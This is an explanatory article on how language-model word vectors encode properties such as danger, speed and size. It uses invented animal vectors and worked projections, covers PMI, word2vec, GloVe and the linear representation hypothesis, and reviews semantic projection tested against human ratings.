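# How language models encode properties such as lethality and speed in word vectors

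## How a tiger and a rattlesnake become vectors

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It can only compute with numbers, so it takes in each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any position in the list. Researchers can still use a word's vector to estimate how dangerous, fast or large the thing it names is. Research on how such properties get into the vectors, and whether models use them, draws on linguistics, psychology and interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

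A tiger and a rattlesnake can both kill a person, but the tiger is larger and faster. A person might describe them in a table with one row per animal and columns for lethality, speed and size. Some databases work roughly this way. For example, an online collection of common-sense facts lists *rattlesnake HasA rattle* with two labeled scores, 0.688 for typicality and 0.760 for saliency.

The numbers in early word vectors had labels too. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces the idea of a word as a point in space to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who found in the 1950s that the feeling a word carries varies mainly along three scales: pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. On those scales "cub" is (6.71, 3.95, 4.24), where the first number is the pleasantness score, as it is for every word.

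A language model's word vectors are much longer than the rows of such a table, and they have no column headings. They contain 4,096 numbers per word in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*. In the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey*, Gabriel Grand, who co-led a study of word vectors and human judgement, said of the vectors' hundreds of dimensions that "we have no idea what any dimension means".

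### Where the vectors sit

The transformer, the standard design for a language model, has vectors in an embedding matrix at the start, a stack of layers in the middle and an output matrix at the end. Before the text reaches the embedding matrix, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common word like "tiger" is often a single token, but a rarer one like "rattlesnake" may be split into several. A researcher who wants one vector for the whole word then has to decide how to get it, for instance by using the vector at the last fragment.

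The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "tiger", which is the token's embedding. The row stays fixed after training, so "a hungry tiger" and "a paper tiger" both start from the same numbers for "tiger".

Each layer then updates the vector at every token's position, using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector a layer produces for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "tiger" starts with the same embedding in "hungry tiger" and "paper tiger", but its hidden states differ because the layers add information from "hungry" or "paper". In a model with 32 layers, one occurrence of the word has an embedding and 32 hidden states, and a property may be easy to read from some of these vectors and hard to read from others.

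The output matrix again holds one vector per token, this time for producing the token. To predict the next token, the model compares the last hidden state of the text so far with every vector in the output matrix. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x, γ(y) is the output vector for the token y, and the dot stands for the dot product explained below. The larger the dot product, the likelier the token. Thomas (2025), in *LLM from scratch 15 from context vectors to logits*, describes being taken aback that this last step amounts to a single matrix multiplication. All the work of deciding what should come next has to be finished by then, in a form that dot products can pick up.

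Some models, including GPT-2, save space by also using the embedding matrix as the output matrix, which is called weight tying. In a model without weight tying, "tiger" has two separate stored vectors, and a property that shows up in one may not show up equally well in the other. "Embedding" usually means a fixed, stored vector, which is also the older usage, but Park and colleagues use the word for λ(x). Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, points out from Park and colleagues' code that λ(x) is the hidden state of the last token at the last layer.

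### Measuring along a direction

Real word vectors are too long to work through by hand, so the vectors in the following table are invented and have only three coordinates each. A coordinate is the number at a fixed position in the vector. The last three columns give projections, which are derived in the next paragraphs.

| | Invented vector | Danger | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (7, 1, 2) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
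| rattlesnake | (1, 7, 2) | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| hare | (−3, −3, −6) | −6 | 3 | −3 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies the coordinates in matching positions and adds up the results. For tiger and rattlesnake it is 7×1 + 1×7 + 2×2 = 18. Long vectors give large dot products whatever their meaning, so researchers often divide by the lengths of both vectors to get the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. All three invented vectors have length √54, so the cosine similarity of tiger and rattlesnake is 18/54, or 1/3. The hare's cosine similarity with either of them is −2/3.

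By this measure the tiger and the rattlesnake are only mildly alike. To compare them on danger alone one needs a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates. Let the danger direction be (2, 2, 1)/3, a vector of length 1. The projection of an animal onto it is the dot product of the two:

tiger: (2×7 + 2×1 + 1×2)/3 = 6

rattlesnake: (2×1 + 2×7 + 1×2)/3 = 6

The two lethal animals, the tiger and the rattlesnake, have the same lethality, but the tiger's comes mostly from its first coordinate and the rattlesnake's mostly from its second. The same sum gives the rest of the table, using (2, −1, −2)/3 for speed and (1, −2, 2)/3 for size.

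None of the three coordinates measures danger on its own. The third is 2 for the tiger and the rattlesnake and −6 for the hare, but it matches danger only because the example has just three animals. A manatee, which is harmless, slow and large, has projections of −6, −3 and 3. Its vector is (−5, −5, 2), so its third coordinate equals the tiger's. The weighted sum of the coordinates gives the right danger score for all four animals.

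The projections also explain the low cosine similarity. The three directions are at right angles, so the dot product of tiger and rattlesnake is the sum of one product per direction: 6×6 for danger, 3×(−3) for speed and 3×(−3) for size, which again gives 18. Both animals score high on danger, but their opposite scores on speed and size cancel half of that contribution. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) uses projections because overall similarity combines every respect in which two things can be compared. In its example, dolphins and alligators are close in size but far apart in danger, and a single distance between their vectors can't express both facts.

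The directions were given in the invented example, but researchers have to find them in a real model. They can, for instance, subtract the vector for "safe" from the vector for "dangerous", or train a small model on animals whose danger people have already rated.

### What it means for a property to be implicit

A property is implicit in a vector when it has no label, its value is spread over several coordinates, and a simple operation, such as a projection, recovers that value. Bau calls this arrangement of values a distributed representation and contrasts it with a local representation, in which a single neuron stands for a single concept.

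The last condition matters most. Anyone with an encyclopedia can look up how lethal a tiger is from the spelling "t-i-g-e-r" or from the token's serial number in the vocabulary, but the knowledge is in the encyclopedia, so neither the spelling nor the number encodes lethality. A projection can hold very little knowledge of its own, because it has only one weight per coordinate and must use the same weights for the tiger, the hare and animals that played no part in choosing them. If the values still come out right, the information must have been in the vectors.

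Grand and colleagues instead write that the geometry of word embeddings "explicitly represents" such knowledge. The disagreement is mostly about wording. They are emphasizing how easily the property can be extracted, whereas calling it "implicit" emphasizes that inspecting single coordinates would not reveal it.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models in general represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing a hidden state as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts it encodes. The invented tiger fits this exactly, since 6 times the danger direction plus 3 times the speed direction plus 3 times the size direction gives (7, 1, 2). Real models are less tidy, if only because they seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have coordinates,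 so the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also argue that the usual loose form of the hypothesis, which says that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that fails the test can be left out of the "some". They recommend tying every such claim to a particular model, a place in that model, a property and a set of data. For example, "language models encode danger linearly" is too vague to test, but researchers can test whether a linear function of the layer-12 hidden state predicts people's danger ratings for these 34 animals to within a stated error.

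### Three questions

Talk of a model "encoding" lethality runs together three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

Lee and colleagues say a property can be read out at a given place in the model if some linear function of the vectors there predicts it with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. A low error shows that the information is present and easy to extract.

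A language model might encode a property such as lethality in the embedding matrix or in one of the layers. Within a layer, the property might be encoded in a single neuron, a direction or a larger set of directions. Measuring it in the embedding matrix alone does not show what the layers do with it afterwards.

A property can be readable from a model's hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model completes "After the rattlesnake bit her, she needed" with "antivenom". The danger of rattlesnakes may be readable from the hidden state but contribute nothing to this answer if the model relies on a direct link between the two words. To show that the model uses the property, Lee and colleagues require an intervention in which a researcher changes the property in the vector and checks whether the output changes as expected for the new value.

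*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that reading a property and intervening on it involve different mathematical objects, though both are lists of the same length. Suppose the invented animals' vectors are in a model's output matrix, and we multiply the third coordinate of every output vector by ten and divide the third coordinate of every final hidden state by ten. The two changes cancel in every dot product, so the model's predictions stay the same. The tiger is now (7, 1, 20) and the rattlesnake (1, 7, 20). The weights that read danger must become (2, 2, 0.1)/3 to still give 6 for both animals, while the step that raises an animal's danger by one unit becomes (2, 2, 10)/3. Both lists were (2, 2, 1)/3 in the original coordinates, but the rescaling shrank the third entry of the weights and increased the third entry of the step.

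The same change raises the cosine similarity of the two animals from 0.33 to 0.92 without changing the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine one correct way to measure angles between output vectors. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosine similarity, as Yao and colleagues note, but stretching one coordinate does not. Cosine similarity therefore depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce, and a small difference between two cosine similarities is weak evidence about meaning.

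### Lethality and danger

Lethality is the capacity to kill, while danger also includes injury, the chance that an animal will attack, and how threatening it seems. A mosquito that carries malaria is lethal, though few people would call it threatening.

Most studies measure danger rather than lethality. Grand and colleagues defined one end of their scale with "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" and the other with "safe", "harmless" and "calm". People rated the animals between the same two sets of words, and their ratings served as the standard. Only "deadly" refers directly to killing, and "calm" describes a temperament. A projection that matches the ratings is therefore evidence that word vectors encode perceived danger. Showing that they encode lethality requires separate evidence, such as a comparison with the number of deaths each animal causes.

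The rattlesnake's invented speed score of −3 refers to how fast it travels over the ground. Its strike is much faster. Some snakes complete theirs in 60 milliseconds, according to Nautilus' *The Secrets of Deadly Snake Bites* (2025). Texts about rattlesnakes describe both the crawl and the strike, so a vector learned from them may well mix the two speeds.

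## How word statistics put properties into vectors

A language model learns from text, so whatever its vectors encode about danger must come from how people use words. The oldest account of how this could work is the distributional hypothesis, which says that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin credit it to the 1950s linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. These linguists noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words, such as "eye" and "examined". Harris added that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their surroundings, which suggests that one could measure meaning by counting nearby words.

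Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers don't know. A reader who sees it "sauteed with garlic" and served "over rice" will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear near the same words.

This explains why "tiger" ends up near "lion", but not why danger should have its own direction, shared by otherwise dissimilar animals such as tigers and rattlesnakes. To explain that, we have to look at which contexts two words share.

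### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts mostly show how common a word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the number of times a word and a context occur together with the number expected by chance:

PMI = log2 [observed × N / (word count × context count)]

N is the total number of word-context pairs, where a context might be any word within four places of the target. In the following invented example, N is 100,000,000. "Tiger" occurs in 100,000 pairs and "rattlesnake" in 10,000. The context "killed" occurs in 200,000 pairs and "chased" in 400,000.

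| | Context | Observed | Expected by chance | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | killed | 1,600 | 200 | 3 |
| rattlesnake | killed | 160 | 20 | 3 |
| tiger | chased | 1,600 | 400 | 2 |
| rattlesnake | chased | 10 | 40 | −2 |

By chance, "tiger" would appear with "killed" 100,000 × 200,000 / 100,000,000 = 200 times. It actually does so 1,600 times, or eight times as often, which gives a score of log2(8) = 3 bits. "Rattlesnake" is ten times rarer, but its expected and actual counts with "killed" are both ten times smaller, so its score is also 3 bits. The two words' scores differ for "chased", which appears with "tiger" at four times the chance rate and with "rattlesnake" at a quarter of the chance rate.

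The rattlesnake's −2 is based on only ten observations. Ten more would raise it to −1, and with none the formula would give minus infinity. Jurafsky and Martin warn that negative scores are unreliable unless the collection of text is enormous, and that very rare words tend to get very high scores. A common remedy replaces every negative score with zero. Here that would erase the evidence that rattlesnakes are slow, because 0 also means no association.

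Counting neighbouring words also ignores who did what to whom. "The tiger killed a villager" and "poachers killed the tiger" each add one to the count of "killed" near "tiger", although only the first describes a dangerous tiger.

### From a table to directions

A full table of this kind has a column for every context word, often tens of thousands. Word vectors have far fewer coordinates, so the table has to shrink. A small invented table of PMI scores shows the effect of shrinking it.

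| | killed | deadly | chased | outran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| rattlesnake | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| hare | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| manatee | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

The columns for "killed" and "deadly" are identical, and so are those for "chased" and "outran". Two numbers are therefore enough to describe each animal's row: (3, 2) for the tiger, (3, −2) for the rattlesnake, (−3, 2) for the hare and (−3, −2) for the manatee. If "killed" and "deadly" get the vector (1, 0) and "chased" and "outran" get (0, 1), the dot product of an animal's vector and a context's vector equals their entry in the table.

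The table doesn't require one coordinate to measure danger and the other speed, as they seem to here, because rotating all the vectors by the same angle leaves every dot product unchanged. After a turn of about 53 degrees, the tiger is (0.2, 3.6), the rattlesnake is (3.4, 1.2) and "killed" is (0.6, 0.8). The tiger's score with "killed" is 0.2 × 0.6 + 3.6 × 0.8, which is still 3, and the rattlesnake's is also still 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) now measures danger, which neither coordinate does alone. That direction exists because "killed" and "deadly" vary together across the animals.

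Compressing a real table loses some information. The standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the pattern across the columns that accounts for the largest share of the sum of the table's squared values, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on, with one pattern for each available coordinate. In the small table, the danger pattern accounts for 72 of the total of 104 and the speed pattern for the other 32. If the vectors had only one coordinate, the method would keep danger and drop speed, and the tiger and the rattlesnake would get the same vector. So a property gets a direction only if it affects enough contexts, strongly enough, to be among the patterns the method keeps.

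### What word2vec and GloVe compute

The word2vec program, which made word vectors popular in 2013, goes through a text one pair of words at a time, adjusting its vectors along the way. It never builds a table, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that its most widely used version in effect compresses a table of PMI scores.

That version gives every word one vector, w, for its role as a target and another, c, for its role as a context. For each real pair in the text, the program draws k random contexts to make false pairs. It then adjusts the vectors so that 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) approaches the probability that a pair is real. With k = 5, the pair of "tiger" and "killed" comes up 1,600 times as a real pair and about 5 × 200 = 1,000 times as a false one. The best dot product is the logarithm of the odds, log(1,600/1,000). For "rattlesnake"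 the odds are 160 to 100, so its best dot product with "killed" is the same. In general

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough coordinates for every dot product to reach its own best value, but in practice they have too few. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors for 189,533 words with at most 1,000 coordinates. At k = 5, the result missed the best possible training score by 39% with 100 coordinates and by 7% with 1,000. The program also gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. In the invented counts, "tiger" appears with "chased" as a real pair 1,600 times and "rattlesnake" with "chased" only ten times, so the rattlesnake's slowness has much less influence on the vectors.

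A closer fit to the table doesn't guarantee better vectors, either. Levy and Goldberg also used the table's own rows as word vectors, with negative values set to zero. These vectors had almost exactly the best possible training score, but they solved at most 47% of a set of grammatical analogies ("good" is to "best" as "smart" is to what?), compared with up to 63% for word2vec.

Levy and Goldberg's result explains what the dot products represent, but not why one property should correspond to one direction for many different words. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from that question. They compared "ice" with "steam" in a collection of 6 billion tokens. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was closer to 1 for "water", which is related to both words (1.36), and for "fashion", which is related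 to neither (0.96). A ratio far from 1 therefore identifies a context word that distinguishes "ice" from "steam".

The same works for the two animals. "Killed" makes up 1.6% of the contexts of each, a ratio of 1. "Chased" makes up 1.6% for the tiger and 0.1% for the rattlesnake, a ratio of 16. What they share drops out and their difference in speed remains. GloVe, the method Pennington and colleagues derived from this, looks for vectors such that

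(w_i − w_j) · c_k = log(P_ik / P_jk),

where P_ik is the probability of context k near word i. This ties a difference between two vectors to a difference in meaning. But Pennington and colleagues got there partly by decree. They required the ratio to depend on the difference between the vectors because vector spaces are linear and this seemed the most natural choice. GloVe shows that linear directions fit the statistics of text well. It can't show why they turn up in models whose designers made no such choice.

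Zero counts are a problem here too, because they have no logarithm and make up 75–95% of the table. GloVe skips them and gives less weight to pairs seen fewer than 100 times. "Rattlesnake" and "chased", seen together ten times, would get a weight of 0.18, while the other three pairs would get the full weight of 1.

### Why a property keeps the same direction

In the small table of four animals, the tiger's vector minus the rattlesnake's is (0, 4), and so is the hare's minus the manatee's. Going from a slow animal to a fast one therefore adds the same vector whether the animals are lethal or harmless. Analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen follow the same pattern.

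*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the pattern from a simple model of language in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal. Each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring with another word by its own factor, regardless of the word's other attributes. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns this product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. The word's vector is then a constant plus one fixed step for each attribute, so analogies hold exactly.

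Compressing the plain ratios instead of their logarithms mixes products of several attributes into the vectors, and analogies then work well only when the attributes have weak and similar effects. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. The logarithms did better than the plain ratios, as the model predicts.

The model's weak point is its assumption that attributes affect word statistics independently. Speed affects which words appear near an animal's name differently depending on whether the animal is dangerous, since fast prey "fled" and fast predators "pounced". Words with several senses are another problem, and Korchinski and colleagues give "bank" as an example. In a test with 12 attributes, they deleted 85% of the possible words at random and added noise to the counts, and the analogies survived. Random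 noise is a mild test, though, because it averages out over many contexts, while the "fled" effect is systematic and does not.

Real vectors are less consistent than those in the model. The GloVe paper reports 75% accuracy on the standard analogy test, but Lee and colleagues point out that accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

Danger is also a matter of degree, which yes-or-no attributes can't express. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study graded properties such as historical time in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that the association between two words depends only on how far apart the words are on the scale, so that 1910 and 1920 are as strongly associated as 1950 and 1960. They prove that, under this assumption, the main patterns in the vectors follow waves along the scale. A weighted sum of these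 waves estimates a word's position, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia matched the predictions for months and years.

The assumption probably doesn't carry over to danger. Neighbouring years appear together because the same events involve both. Deadly animals may appear together in lists of deadly animals, but writers have little reason to mention a hare and a manatee in the same sentence just because both are harmless.

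### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts the next token, which is a different task from sorting real word pairs from false ones. The arithmetic is similar all the same. With λ(x) again as the final hidden state and γ(y) as a token's output vector, dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)).

As in GloVe, a ratio of probabilities becomes a difference between vectors, but here this follows from the standard output rule of language models and did not have to be added. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its prediction error. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model with fixed context vectors, gradient descent settles on values for which such differences match the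 log-odds in the training text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise traces concepts to the principal components, or strongest patterns, of the training data's statistics.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why vector differences for the same concept should be parallel. In the paper's model, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. Suppose that in every text that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then γ(king) − γ(queen) and γ(man) − γ(woman) have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such text. The two differences must therefore be parallel, apart from any components perpendicular to all these hidden states.

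The odds are rarely so constant in real text, so Jiang and colleagues give another argument that doesn't require constant odds. Some texts call for a female word, which makes "king" almost impossible. The exponential rule gives a probability close to zero only when the dot products are very different, so training keeps pushing "king" and "queen" apart along the direction that separates male from female texts. It pushes "man" and "woman" apart in the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two differences, "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman", end up pointing in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.

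The proof covers one part of the training problem in isolation, and the model behind it assumes that every token stands for a unique combination of concepts. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities between differences for the same concept were between 0.97 and 1. They were clearly lower in Meta's Llama 2, though differences for the same concept were still better aligned than those for different concepts. Lee and colleagues note that the argument applies only to the model's last layer, because it depends on the step from hidden state to token. It therefore can't explain a danger direction in the middle of a model.

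Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, look at a hidden layer and follow it through training. They ask how parallel a concept's direction is when measured in two settings. For the animals, this means comparing the tiger minus the rattlesnake with the hare minus the manatee. For a small network with two yes-or-no concepts and no nonlinear steps, they solve the whole course of training exactly. The cosine similarity ends at

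(1 − √(a·b)) / (1 + √(a·b)).

Here a describes the network's inputs and b describes the targets it learns to produce. Each is the strength of the interaction between the two concepts divided by the strength of the concept itself. Contexts such as "fled", which go with speed only in harmless animals, contribute to the interaction. The final similarity is 0.6 if a and b are both 0.25, and 1 if either is zero.

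This is more realistic than assuming that directions always become perfectly parallel. Yang and colleagues remark that next-token prediction can have noisy targets, because each target is a single word drawn from many that could have followed. When the concept is stronger than the interaction, the similarity can rise above its final value during training. If the network's initial weights are very small, the similarity stays close to 1 for a long time. How parallel the directions look can therefore depend on when training stopped.

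The exact solutions rest on strong assumptions, including symmetric data and output weights that are always optimal. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, and Yang and colleagues prove that two common kinds never make a concept's directions more parallel and generally make them less so. They checked this in Google's Gemma 4 E2B with 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Removing the nonlinear step just before the vectors they measured made the directions more parallel for all 18 language pairs. Probes trained on the altered vectors were only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

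### Reporting bias

In all of these theories, the structure comes from what people write, and people leave out what their readers already know. They rarely write that tigers are dangerous, for example. This mismatch between how well known a fact is and how often people state it is called reporting bias. It can even reverse the evidence. People are more likely to describe a grass snake as "harmless" than to describe a hare that way, so a count of that one word could make snakes look safer than hares.

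Word vectors can still encode danger through indirect contexts. A report on a rattlesnake mentions venom, a bite and a hospital, and one on a tiger mentions prey and mauled villagers, even if neither uses the word "dangerous". Suppose twenty context words, including "dangerous", are associated with danger, and "rattlesnake" scores 3 bits with each. If the context vectors stay fixed, the best danger coordinate for "rattlesnake" is the average of the twenty scores. Setting its score with "dangerous" to zero lowers that average only from 3 to 2.85.

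Compression produces a shared danger direction only if the indirect contexts of dangerous animals overlap. "Venom" appears near "rattlesnake", and "mauled" near "tiger". If the two anim​als' names had no contexts like "killed", "attack" and "victim" in common, compression would produce one direction for snakes and another for big cats.

Deletion experiments support the idea that many weak clues can replace a direct one. Korchinski and colleagues zeroed the table cells for analogy pairs such as "king" and "queen", and accuracy on Wikipedia analogies barely fell. In their model, this is because the deletion affects so few cells. With 8 attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells, and only 256 of those cells are zeroed. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate length. The many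 other words that vary with the season were enough to put the months in order.

These experiments removed cases where related words appear together. A more direct test of reporting bias would remove statements of the property itself, such as every sentence that calls an animal dangerous. The vectors could then be retrained and checked to see whether danger can still be read from them.

Indirect clues in text are not enough to encode every property or relation. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear structure for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Text also conveys some sensory properties poorly. It conveys danger better, and projections of word vectors recover much of people's ratings of it.

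The clues can also be biased. How often "killed" appears near an animal's name depends on how often people write about the deaths it causes, and a fatal shark attack is more likely to make the news than a death from malaria. A danger direction learned from such reports is likely to rank sharks above mosquitoes, even though mosquitoes kill far more people.

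## Reading danger and speed from pairs of opposite words

If word vectors contain a danger direction, a researcher can look for it using words for the property itself. Subtracting the vector for "safe" from the vector for "dangerous" gives a property axis, a direction meant to represent a single property. In the procedure Grand and colleagues call semantic projection, the researcher picks words for the two ends of a scale, subtracts the vectors at one end from those at the other, averages the differences, and projects the nouns' vectors onto the average.

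*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) describes how Osgood, in the 1950s, had people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Semantic projection uses the same kind of scale but computes each word's rating with a dot product instead of asking people for it.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose "dangerous" has the vector (3, 2, 2), "safe" has (1, 0, 1), "fast" has (2, 0, 0), and "slow" has (0, 1, 2). For each of the four animals, the table gives the dot product of its vector with each of these, and the difference between the two dot products in each pair of opposites.

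| | dangerous | safe | Difference | fast | slow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 27 | 9 | 18 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| rattlesnake | 21 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 11 | −9 |
| hare | −27 | −9 | −18 | −6 | −15 | 9 |
| manatee | −21 | −3 | −18 | −10 | −1 | −9 |

The tiger scores higher than the rattlesnake with "dangerous", 27 to 21, but it also scores higher with "safe", 9 to 3. This is because the two adjectives share a part, (2, 1, 1.5), that has nothing to do with danger. "Dangerous" is this part plus (1, 1, 0.5), and "safe" is this part minus (1, 1, 0.5). With either adjective, the shared part adds 18 to the tiger's score and 12 to the rattlesnake's. Subtracting "safe" from "dangerous" removes it and leaves (2, 2, 1), with which both animals score 18. Dividing this vector by its length, 3, gives the danger direction used earlier, and the scores of 18 become the earlier projections of 6.

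Measuring speed with the word "fast" alone ranks the rattlesnake (2) above the hare (−6). Subtracting "slow" corrects the order, giving the hare 9 and the rattlesnake −9.

Real opposites have a lot in common. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, cites a definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. People speak of dangerous roads and safe roads, dangerous drugs and safe drugs, so the two words appear in mostly the same contexts. Their vectors also share an offset that has little to do with meaning. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which uses the same kind of axis to score images of objects, notes that a component shared by almost all embeddings dominates each individual word vector, and that subtracting the antonym's vector cancels it.

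This offset would be harmless if every animal had the same dot product with it, because it would add the same amount to every score. It distorts the order only when the animals differ along it, as the tiger and the rattlesnake do along (2, 1, 1.5). The animals' own vectors also contain an offset, which subtracting "safe" from "dangerous" doesn't remove. That offset can shift all the scores up or down together, so in a real embedding only the order of the animals and the differences between their scores are meaningful, and a projection of zero doesn't mean that an animal is neither safe nor dangerous.

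Under GloVe's training rule, the dot product of "dangerous" minus "safe" with the context vector for "tiger" is the logarithm of how many times more likely "tiger" is to appear near "dangerous" than near "safe". Semantic projection uses the word vector for "tiger" instead of its context vector, so this holds only roughly. This is still a reason to use a second adjective, because a common animal appears more often than a rare one near both adjectives, and the ratio cancels this difference in frequency.

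### Averaging over several pairs

An axis built from one pair of opposites is unreliable because every sense of a word affects its vector, and "fast" can also mean going without food, just as "safe" can mean a steel box. Grand and colleagues therefore used three words at each end. For speed they chose "fast", "speedy" and "quick" against "slow", "sluggish" and "gradual". They took the difference between each word at one end and each word at the other, which gives nine differences that they call lines, and averaged these to get the axis. Averaging the three words at each end and subtracting one average from the other gives the same result, so the nine lines contain no more information than the six words.

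"Gradual" is an odd word to use for animals because it describes changes more than movements. Suppose its invented vector is (0, 3, 0). The line from "gradual" to "fast" is then (2, −3, 0), which wrongly scores the manatee above the hare, 5 to 3. Averaging this line with the good line from "slow" to "fast" gives (2, −2, −1). On this axis the tiger scores 10, the hare 6, the manatee −2 and the rattlesnake −14. The fast animals again score highest, but the tiger and the hare no longer tie as they should. Averaging reduces the error from one bad word, but it can't help if all the words at one end are off in the same way.

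*Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, measured how well the nine lines agree. On average, a line lay 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight (a cosine similarity of 0.533). The corresponding angle between lines for different properties was 84.5 degrees, close to a right angle.

The first figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because each line shares a word with four of the other eight. The line from "safe" to "dangerous", for example, shares "dangerous" with two other lines and "safe" with two more. Because of this overlap, even six unrelated word vectors of equal length would give a cosine similarity of 0.43, or an angle of 65 degrees. The real lines agree only a little better than that, so a different choice of words could give a noticeably different axis.

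### The test against human ratings

Grand and colleagues tested the method on nine categories of nouns: animals, clothing, professions, sports, weather phenomena, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. They paired each category with some of 17 properties, including danger, speed, size, cost and gender. Many of the 153 possible combinations make no sense, such as first names by temperature, so they used their own judgement and a survey of 50 people to choose 56. For each combination, 25 people rated every noun on a slider from 0 to 100. The raters hardly agreed with one another on four combinations, such as clothing by size, so the researchers dropped these, leaving 52 tests.

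The word vectors came from GloVe, had 300 coordinates each, and were trained on about 42 billion tokens of web text. The ratings were used only to check the axes.

Two measures compare the projections with the average ratings. The first is the correlation r. When the projections are plotted against the ratings, r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The second is the share of pairs that have the same order in both, for example pairs of animals where the one rated more dangerous also has the higher projection. Random guessing gets about half of the pairs right.

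The median correlation between the projections and the ratings over the 52 tests was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the right order was 65%. A correlation of 0.47 means that the projections account for about 22% of the variation in the ratings. Noise in the ratings explains little of the remaining variation, since the median correlation between one half of the raters and the other was 0.94. Adjusting for this noise raises the 0.47 only to 0.52. In 32 of the 52 tests, both measures were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

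These medians hide a wide spread. First names by gender reached 0.94, while cities by cost came out at about −0.15, which is no better than chance. Animals alone cover most of the range:

| Animals by | r | Pairs in the right order | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| wetness | 0.79 | 76% | yes |
| gender | 0.70 | 73% | yes |
| size | 0.67 | 74% | yes |
| danger | 0.60 | 70% | yes |
| speed | 0.36 | 62% | no |
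| intelligence | 0.08 | 55% | no |
| weight | 0.07 | 51% | no |
| loudness | −0.08 | 48% | no |

The 34 animals make 561 pairs, so the danger axis got about 390 pairs right and 170 wrong. The list included "tiger" and "snake" but not "rattlesnake". The McGovern Institute cites dolphins and tigers as an example the vectors got right, placing them close together in size and far apart in danger.

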